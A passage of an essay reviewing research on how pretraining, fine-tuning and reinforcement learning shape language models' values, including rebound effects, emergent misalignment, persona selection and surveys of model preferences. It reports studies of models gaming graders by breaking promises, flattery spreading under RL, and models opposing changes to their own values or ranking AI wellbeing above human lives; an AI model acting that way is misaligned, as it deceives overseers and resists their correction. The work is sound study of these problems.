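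The theorem describes a model that compresses all three data sets together. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include the pretraining text, and nothing in the training objective refers to it. Any pull toward it has to come from the weights, which the theorem doesn't describe. The proof also assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. The argument is better treated as a reason to expect elasticity, with the experiments as the evidence.

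#### Resistance and rebound

Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained an earlier snapshot on a later one's answers (forward) and the later one on the earlier one's answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were sizeable, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also used different target texts, so if the earlier snapshots' answers were more predictable, the backward loss would be lower even without resistance.

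Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster under reverse training. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the initial training began the reverse training with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended lower. The decline was fast at first, then slowed. They attribute the fast drop to rebound and the slowdown to resistance near the pretrained state. The pattern was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

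The experiment shows that a small amount of opposing data can undo alignment. It is weaker evidence for a pull toward pretraining, because the second stage trained the model on the same behaviour that then appeared. A model that starts writing negative reviews after training on negative reviews may just have learned from them. To test whether a model reverts without being trained to, researchers have to train it on something unrelated to the behaviour.

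### Training on harmless data

Tice and colleagues ran such a test by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, whatever text about AI the models had seen in pretraining. The researchers report no sign of elasticity in this setting.

Training on harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips) made all four main models give extreme answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI kept its good leaning through neutral training, but it had no dependable advantage over the others when the data were harmful.

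Harmless data can weaken alignment too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two assistants on ordinary instructions and measured how often they complied with harmful requests afterward. They compared sets of 3,000 examples that differed in gradient size, or how much each example would change the weights. For Qwen-2.5-7B, compliance rose from 2.1 percent to 5.8 percent with medium-gradient examples, 12.7 percent with random examples and 18.4 percent with the largest-gradient examples. Large-gradient examples also left the output distributions closer to the pretrained model's and further from the aligned model's.

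That is the best evidence for a pull toward pretraining under harmless data, but the movement was partial. Even after training on the large-gradient examples, Llama-3.1-8B's output was much closer to the aligned model's (a distance of 0.14) than to the pretrained model's (0.51). These examples were mostly tasks that call for a very short answer, where an assistant would normally write at length, so some of the shift may be a return to a terse style, with weaker refusals as a side effect.

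### A lasting trace of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the pretraining data. They split the effect of a fine-tuning step into a driving force, which depends on the new examples, and a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, where a reply is a single token, the rebound force is

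−a c₊ + (1 − a) c₋

where a is the probability of an aligned reply. The term c₊ measures how concentrated the aligned replies are, as the sum of their squared probabilities within that group, and c₋ does the same for the misaligned replies. A negative force makes aligned replies less likely.

An assistant might refuse a dangerous request 90 percent of the time and otherwise give one of ten equally likely harmful answers. If it always refuses with the same sentence, c₊ is 1, c₋ is 0.1 and the force is −0.89. If it uses ten different refusals equally often, c₊ is also 0.1 and the force is only −0.08. Varied training data should therefore make alignment more stable.

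The formula contains no term for the pretrained model. If the two kinds of reply are equally varied, the force is zero when half the replies are aligned, regardless of how many were aligned after pretraining. In this simple case, the force alone does not return the model to its pretrained behaviour.

The experiments support several of these predictions. Models trained on safe replies quickly became unsafe when they were then trained on unsafe ones. Models trained on harmful advice lost most of their misconduct after a few steps of training on good advice. The rebound therefore occurs in both directions, toward good behaviour as well as bad. Models that had learned a single refusal sentence also became unsafe faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

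Huang and colleagues then tested what remained after training was reversed. They trained models one way, trained them back until their scores matched the starting point, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the original training had been, the faster the models relearned it. The reversed models also assigned different probabilities from the starting model. In one run on safe replies, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the starting model. After a full reversal, it was −1.152 in a model with 128 steps of earlier safety training and −1.041 in one with 1,024 steps. In the latter, the typical probability of a token in a safe reply was about 35 percent, up from 25 percent in the starting model, although its behaviour looked the same as at the start.

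The starting model had not been through the reversal, which used replies to the same prompts, so part of the first increase may come from earlier training on those prompts. The further rise with longer safety training is better evidence of a lasting trace. Huang and colleagues consider it compatible with elasticity but point out that a pull toward pretraining doesn't explain it. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they did not measure the two forces directly.

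### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that Ji and colleagues' later training pushed their models toward the opposite behaviour, whereas Tice and colleagues used unrelated tasks. Post-training had already included the same kinds of multiple-choice questions and programming examples, so these tasks would probably produce small gradients, which Bach and colleagues found do the least damage. Tice and colleagues had also post-trained their models on millions of varied conversations, which, according to Huang and colleagues, should produce a weak rebound force.

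Most of the models in the Tice experiment also had little room to rebound. As the table shows, post-training had moved three of the four main models by at most about 11 points, so even a full return would have been small. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was a better test, because a full return would have taken it from between 21 and 27 percent to 51 percent. Its stability is good evidence against a strong pull, but it comes from one training run.

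The studies also measured different things. Refusing dangerous requests may be easier to disrupt than choosing the better of two listed actions, and the tone of a film review is hardly a value. None of the experiments tracked a whole set of values to see whether they returned together. A base model may not have a single set to return to, since it can play many characters, and adding one phrase to the prompt lowered the ordinary assistant's misalignment rate from 41 to 34 percent.

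When each generation of a model is trained starting from the previous one's weights, effects of earlier training can accumulate undetected. Two models that score the same on a safety test may then change in different ways when trained on the next round of data.

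## Experiments that change the post-training

To find out how much post-training contributes to a model's values, researchers can keep the base model fixed and vary the post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and tracked the opinions expressed in their responses during training.

They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At regular intervals, each model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers took the average over a topic's questions as the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

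### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stance

Each base model went through SFT on one of two popular data sets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with answers. With WildChat, the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

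Developers normally use these data sets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, this SFT was already one step in a chain, because the new model picked up an older assistant's post-trained prior by training on that assistant's everyday answers.

Preference training came next, using DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or SimPO. PPO trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. SimPO keeps no copy of the starting model and mostly stops changing the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues report minimal change in values on two common preference data sets. That fits the results for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points. But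 support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had added on immigration.

They attribute the generally small effect to the data. The preferred and rejected answers in these sets mostly differ in style or length and take similar positions, so the pairs contain little information about values. To test this, they had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the same side as preferred throughout. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO allowed more drift when its penalty was weaker.

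The model rarely expressed opposition after SFT, and when opposition was the preferred side, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward it. We would expect this from the DPO formula, because the same push that raises a stance from 50 to 90 percent raises one from 10 percent only to 50.

### Training on a measured mix of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They chose American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ in their most common answer. They also compared groups by education and religion. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each question in a subset and trained on those. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, with the other group supplying the rest.

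They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights along five paths, all beginning with SFT. Some paths then added DPO, some added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and some added both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and strengthens those that score above their average. The agreement score is the share of answers matching the first group, out of all answers that match either group.

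On the questions covered in training, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic, the model would typically give the Democratic answer more than 70 percent of the time. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues scored the full answer probabilities instead of only the top answer, mixed in unrelated training data, or started from models already trained as assistants. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

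Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences. They made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, and varied the mix in the last stage of training.

| Training path | Exaggeration | What undoes a strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (repeated to undo) | Strong | A roughly balanced mix |
| SFT, DPO | Strong | A clear majority of opposing answers |
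| SFT, GRPO | Weaker | Much as for DPO, except from the most extreme start |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | Weakest | From some starts, no mix |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | Strong | From some starts, no mix |

Models with the same score could still differ in how easily their answers changed. Among models that ended up neutral after two stages, an instruction to give the opposing group's answer changed 58 percent of the relevant answers if the model had been neutral all along, but 5 to 7 percent if it had started out partisan. Scaling back the last stage's changes to the weights flipped 59 percent of such answers in models that training had turned from Republican to Democratic, but 1 percent in models that had been Democratic from the start. These results fit the lasting trace that Huang, Chen and Dong found after reversing safety training.

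### Why a growing majority matters in a chain

Griffiths and Kalish's sampling learners pass on a 60:40 preference unchanged. The models in these experiments mostly didn't, so a chain of them, each trained on the previous one's answers, could behave quite differently. If each generation raised the odds in its training answers to the power 1.5, for example, a 70 percent majority would become 78 percent. A 55 percent majority would grow to 57 percent after one generation, 82 percent after five and 99 percent after eight. If the same opinion started at 45 percent, it would nearly disappear.

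The chain in this example has two attractors, and the starting majority determines which one it reaches. The learners' prior can change the outcome only when the starting split is nearly even, much as in Smith's populations of learners. Liu and colleagues didn't run a chain, and human text, balanced data or a reasoning step could each slow the process. Still, the first model's slight majority could last much longer in such a chain than the theorem for ideal learners implies.

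Removing opinions from the data may not prevent this. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 pronoun puzzles, exam questions or school mathematics problems, none of which asked for an opinion, and the researchers trained three smaller base models on the answers. In every reported comparison, students of the teacher that favoured the first group agreed with that group more than students of the other teacher did, even when the training data were free-form mathematics solutions. The teachers had been trained heavily on opinions, so an ordinary assistant's milder leanings might transfer less.

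### Selecting a character

Liu and colleagues' students learned something more general than the answers they saw. Marks and colleagues offer a possible explanation with their persona selection model, in which post-training refines one of the characters learned in pretraining. If each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, it should also affect the Assistant's behaviour in other situations.

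Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code for people who had asked for ordinary code, and it began saying it wanted to harm humans. Marks and colleagues also cite a harmless example, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then said that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses such names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

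Suppose a base model gives 99 to 1 odds that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a conscientious programmer slips an unrequested security hole into 1 program in 100, while a malicious one does so in 90 out of 100. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 90, so after two examples malice is 98.8 percent likely. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class, both characters will write it and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Experiments support this prediction. Training on the same code no longer produces broad misalignment when the prompt requests insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting.

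Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity controlling emergent misalignment. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and was already present in base models.

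On the strictest version of the view, fine-tuning only updates the odds of different characters. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong, and one of their experiments suggests why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disprefers. Asked to continue the user's sentence, the model gave a probability of 88 percent to the coin result that led to its preferred task and 1 percent to the other. Its base model usually gave each about 50 percent. Because the model was predicting the user's words, a change confined to the Assistant's character shouldn't have affected these probabilities.

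### Is a general trait easier to learn than a narrow one?

Emergent misalignment also gives researchers an unusually direct way to compare prior weights. Training on bad medical advice fits at least two hypotheses, "give bad medical advice" and "do harm in general". If both assign the same probability to every training example, then by Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same, however many such examples the model is trained on. The model's behaviour on unrelated questions therefore reflects which hypothesis had more weight before this training.

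Soligo, Turner and colleagues made this comparison in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general version fitted the training data better for a change of the same size, and it held up better when they disturbed the weights. So a model can learn the narrow habit, but the general one is easier to learn, perhaps because "harmful" is a single concept after pretraining and limiting it to medicine requires an exception.

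Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to avoid the general solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and had better broad alignment. A model's internal activity on particular questions before the harmful training also predicted how aligned it would be on those questions afterwards. This held for activity from both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, which suggests that part of the relevant prior predates post-training.

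Good traits can also generalise. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including some outside the training domains. The prior therefore seems to favour broad traits, whether good or bad. In a chain, this would pull models toward consistent characters, and the data or the judge would influence which ones.

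*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a serious reason not to rely too heavily on these results. It found that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but much of that effect was due to answer length. Once answer lengths were equalised, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. Emergent misalignment also varies across questions. I trust the direction of the general-versus-narrow comparison more than any estimate of the size of the preference.

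### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can score well for reasons its developers never intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one such reason. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

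Ordinary tests can't show whether a model is trying to please the grader when the grader and the developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

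The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. On 14 coding tests, the later snapshots also followed the grader's supposed preferences, on details such as quotation marks, more than earlier ones did. The models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

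This may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including the amount and kind of training, so the failed replication limits how far the o3 result generalises but doesn't contradict it.

#### Why varied training could favour it

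Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. They arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is the average level of a trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's share, and w̄ is the average of w. A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to get higher rewards, whatever the reason. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and the grader passes 60 percent of these and 50 percent of the others. If each answer's share grows in proportion to its pass rate, flattering answers rise to 34 percent of the total after one round and 73 percent after ten. In models trained with GRPO, estimates from Soubki and colleagues' equation closely followed the measured changes.

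Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a related framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking might become more common because tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well across many environments.

A simplified example shows how variety in training could help a reward-seeking strategy. The strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than the habit that suits each environment, and both earn the same reward. Each round of training multiplies the weights of reward-seeking and of that environment's habit by 1.1. After 100 rounds in a single environment, reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer. If the 100 rounds are split equally among ten environments, each habit is reinforced in only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking is reinforced in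 all 100 and grows about 13,800-fold, so it ends up about five times as common as each habit. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even from a very low starting probability.

#### An attractor without fixed values

If this reasoning is right, the attractor of long and varied reinforcement learning is a disposition to do what the current grader rewards. This differs from human-like values because a person who values honesty will usually stay fairly honest under a new manager, while a reward-seeking model's honesty would depend on who was scoring it. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval such a model tracks is undefined when there is no grader. A reward-seeking model might also pass a test of values by giving answers that seem likely to score well.

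Each new model could acquire this disposition again from the same kind of training, so it wouldn't need to pass from one generation to the next through text. A successor that only imitated the old model's answers might learn the honesty in them but not the condition attached to it.

Reward-seeking is also some evidence against the idea that post-training only selects a character. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that strong reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful, which is hard to explain as a choice among human-like personas. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training at a much larger scale could weaken their account, although they had not seen this happen during 2025.

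When nothing outside the model constrains the reward, training runs may not reach a common endpoint. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own rewards in 60 training runs that differed only in random seed and in which of two rating questions they used. The resulting models included a character that loved the universe, a party loyalist, and one that produced word salad. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it gives a reason not to assume that one starting model implies one attractor.

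### A new prior or a reweighted one?

DPO and penalised reinforcement learning aim at a reweighted version of the earlier model. This puts little limit on the final model's behaviour, since a large enough weight can make almost any reply the most likely. The more important question is whether the earlier model's leanings still predict behaviour where post-training gave no direct guidance.

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, SFT largely replaced a model's earlier opinion on the questions it covered, though the model's resistance to later pressure still reflected its history. DPO and GRPO preserved more of the earlier opinion. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how rare the alternative behavior is in the data a model has already learned from. Its models learned from records of games in which an agent usually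 uses a key and sometimes switches to a hammer. When the records contained the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, reinforcement learning closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key.

A test based on Bayes' rule could show whether post-training reweights a base model's prior or replaces it. Two base models that differ only in their pretraining text would receive identical post-training. If post-training only reweights the prior, the same evidence multiplies both models' odds of misconduct by the same factor, so the ratio between those odds doesn't change. If post-training replaces the prior, the odds become equal, even on questions that the post-training didn't cover.

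The alignment pretraining experiment allows a rough version of this test. The odds of misconduct in the two models with late additions differed by a factor of a few hundred before post-training and about six afterwards, so post-training removed much of the difference but not all of it. These odds come from averages over thousands of scenarios, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. A more informative experiment would put both models through a long and varied course of reinforcement learning, then compare them on values that no grader had scored. A persistent gap would show that the pretrained prior still mattered, while convergence would mean that reinforcement learning had supplied most of a new prior.

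## Surveys of the values models hold by default

Finished assistants differ in their training text, their post-training and their developers' aims. A preference that nearly all of them share when a prompt gives little direction is therefore a candidate for the attractor of a long chain. A preference found in only one model family more likely comes from that family's training. Surveys can identify candidates, but they can't show that a chain would move toward them, because the models surveyed don't learn from each other's answers.

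### Ten values in 106 models

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten kinds: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (care for people close by), tradition, conformity and security. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models on these values. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and asked each one in 625 invented situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, danger and social rank. They calculated the scores from the probability of each possible answer, and scored about 95,000 human respondents on the same values.

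Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92 percent of the squared gap came from differences in the average profile, and the rest from differences in the spread of answers. Stimulation was among the top three values for 11 of the 12 large commercial models whose profiles the paper lists, but for only 4 of the 10 smaller open ones, which more often favoured achievement. Conformity was in the top three only for the two Claude models.

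The prominence of stimulation may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. Five language models decided which questions measure which values, and all five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, though most people would probably assign it to benevolence. A model that rates friends as very important therefore gets a higher score for seeking excitement. In the paper's later steering experiments, every reported change in stimulation is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the score there depended on very few questions.

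Stimulation was also among the values that shifted most with the situation, while universalism and benevolence shifted least. At least one of those two ranks in the top three for 11 of the 22 listed models. Universalism and benevolence are less striking results than stimulation, but they are more plausible as stable leanings that models share.

### Size, training stage and family

To find out what determines a model's profile, Zhang and colleagues set up a regression for each of the ten values:

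v = β₀ + β₁ log N + β₂ S + β₃ F + ε

Here v is the model's score when the prompt describes no situation, N is its number of weights, S is 0 for a base model and 1 for a post-trained one, F is the model family, and ε is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The paper does not give the fitted coefficients or the share of the variation that each factor explains, so we can't yet tell whether size, stage or family matters most.

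The paper's comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each version was from the human average on a two-dimensional map of the ten values. Across 24 pairs from the Qwen and Llama families, post-training moved 11 models closer to the human average and 13 further away. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 generation, where the 8-billion-weight model moved from a distance of 5.6 to 1.8 and the 1.7-billion-weight model moved from 1.3 to 5.7. Flattening ten dimensions into two can distort distances, so the individual figures are weak evidence. Still, there is no sign in them that post-training moves all models toward one human-like profile.

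### Do newer releases have narrower values?

The paper maps each model's answers as a cloud of points, and the clouds become tighter from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and from early to later Qwen and Llama models. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and attribute it to larger models, more compression of the training text and heavier alignment training.

Their table of spreads shows a less regular pattern. The spread is 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5. The two largest spreads, 0.453 and 0.480, are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are among the newest models in the table. GPT-2 also had no post-training, so comparing it with GPT-5 mixes the effect of newer generations with the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

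Even if value profiles narrowed steadily from release to release, that wouldn't show that models were approaching an attractor, because successive releases are not a chain of learners with the same prior. Between releases, developers change the architecture, the human text, the example answers and the behaviour they reward. If they select for consistent answers each time, profiles will narrow whatever the prior is. Some output from older models enters the training data of newer ones, but comparing releases can't separate its effect from the effects of those other changes.

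### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, whereas questionnaires measure one opinion at a time. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

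They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 79 percent of the time. If the formula predicts choices well, the preferences are coherent enough for a single ranking to describe them.

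The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. This is the finding most relevant to a shared attractor, but there is a simpler explanation for some of it. If all models had the same underlying preferences but smaller ones answered more erratically, measured similarity would still rise with size. Two models' utilities would correlate at only about 0.5 if half of the variation in each were random noise, but at about 0.9 if noise made up a tenth.

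#### The troubling preferences

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but most of them disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

The figure for lives comes from a further calculation. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same a, one life in the country with the higher b equals exp(Δb / a) lives in the other, where Δb is the difference between their b values. Because this formula is exponential, the rate is very sensitive to the fitted values. Halving a while Δb stayed the same would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. The order of countries is therefore better evidence of a leaning than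 the exact rate.

### Wording, order and context

Critics argue that such preferences depend too much on how the question is asked. In an extreme example, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier test of advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley toward fewer people. It compares four versions of the prompt on four OpenAI models and finds that changing the version shifts the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. It also argues that no version is neutral, so researchers can't find a model's real view by removing flaws from the prompt one by one.

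Asking about each pair of options in both orders and averaging the answers removes order bias from the ranking, but it can also hide a failure to compare the options. A model that always answers "A" will appear perfectly indifferent after averaging, even though its answers don't depend on the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues checked for several of these problems. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the utilities held up under translation into seven languages, different phrasing and option labels, and unrelated text before the question. Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model a writing task, which those checks had left out. They told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had it reason about the choice within that task before answering. A fifth condition gave no task.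 Five models compared 50 outcomes, each making 122,500 choices.

Rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, and outcomes such as nuclear war stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings of human lives, animals and the model's own survival were among the least stable, including the subjects of the most alarming findings in *Utility Engineering*. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog context and for none in the other three contexts.

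Trhlik and colleagues also measured the size of a preference as the ratio between two outcomes' utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. In a separate test of preferences between countries, changing the context significantly affected Llama 3.3 70B's preferences in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the temperature.

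These contexts matter more than the bare question in a chain of models, because each model writes its successor's training data as essays, posts and articles, in whatever mixture the developer requests.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate numerically how much a user would value particular flights, apartments and hotels, instead of choosing between options. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, but the inconsistency is another reason to trust a model's rankings more than its exact numbers.

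### Do the preferences affect a model's work?

The most recent replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), confirms that the rankings are coherent but finds that they do little to motivate the models. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

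They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared pairs of work and preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

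The models could do better work when prompted to. Work written after an explicit request for effort was preferred 77 percent of the time. Attaching a plainly harmful cause lowered quality, and the resulting work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that post-training had probably taught models to reject, so the drop in quality may be a learned form of refusal.

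The experiment suggests that many measured preferences wouldn't affect the general quality of the training data that a model writes for its successor. They could still affect the content of that data when it deals with the subject of a preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal.

### Political and cultural leanings

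Political surveys give the most consistent result across model families. When Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between 150 policy proposals for the United States, the models clustered together, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tests models under 300 configurations of the Political Compass, which has an economic and a social axis. Without instructions to play a character, the larger instruction-tuned models mostly landed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the lean was often mild. On economic questions, the share of left-wing answers ranged from 50 percent (chance) to 71 percent.

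Cultural leanings are harder to establish because their direction depends on the model and their size depends on the context. An earlier study found that GPT-4o-mini favoured countries in the Global North, and the study treated this as a built-in feature of generative AI. When Trhlik and colleagues asked subjective questions, such as which country has a more interesting culture, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models all leaned toward the Global South. All five models shifted toward the Global North when the prompt gave no task and toward the Global South when they were writing a video blog.

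Some cultural surveys also use very few questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examines a popular method that places models on a map of 88 countries using only ten survey items. With so few items, one unusual answer can noticeably change a model's position.

Earlier sections described other differences between model families, such as expectations about trust and the balance between agency and communion in reward models. If a chain keeps using models from one family, leanings like these could matter as much as the ones all families share.

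### What is known about base models

A leaning that exists before post-training is better evidence for a pretrained prior. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political stances of three base models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, and of the post-trained versions of OLMo 3. They used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions.

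Base OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction as its finished versions, but more weakly. It tended to favour social welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and to oppose restrictions on migration. Falcon2 was broadly similar, while Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration. The pretraining data had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training data for OLMo 3 had less political text but a larger imbalance, at 4.5 to 1 in the preference data and 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data.

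Across eight policy areas, base OLMo 3's stances correlated at about 0.9 with those in its pretraining text. But the four pretraining collections correlated with one another at an average of 0.96, so the model's stances would probably have matched any of them. The result is consistent with web text setting the direction of the lean and post-training strengthening it. Ceron and colleagues did not change the data and retrain the models, so they can't show that the text caused the stances.

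#### Why base models are hard to score

A base model may continue a survey question with text that fits none of the options. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that the correlation between its answers and its training text was not statistically significant.

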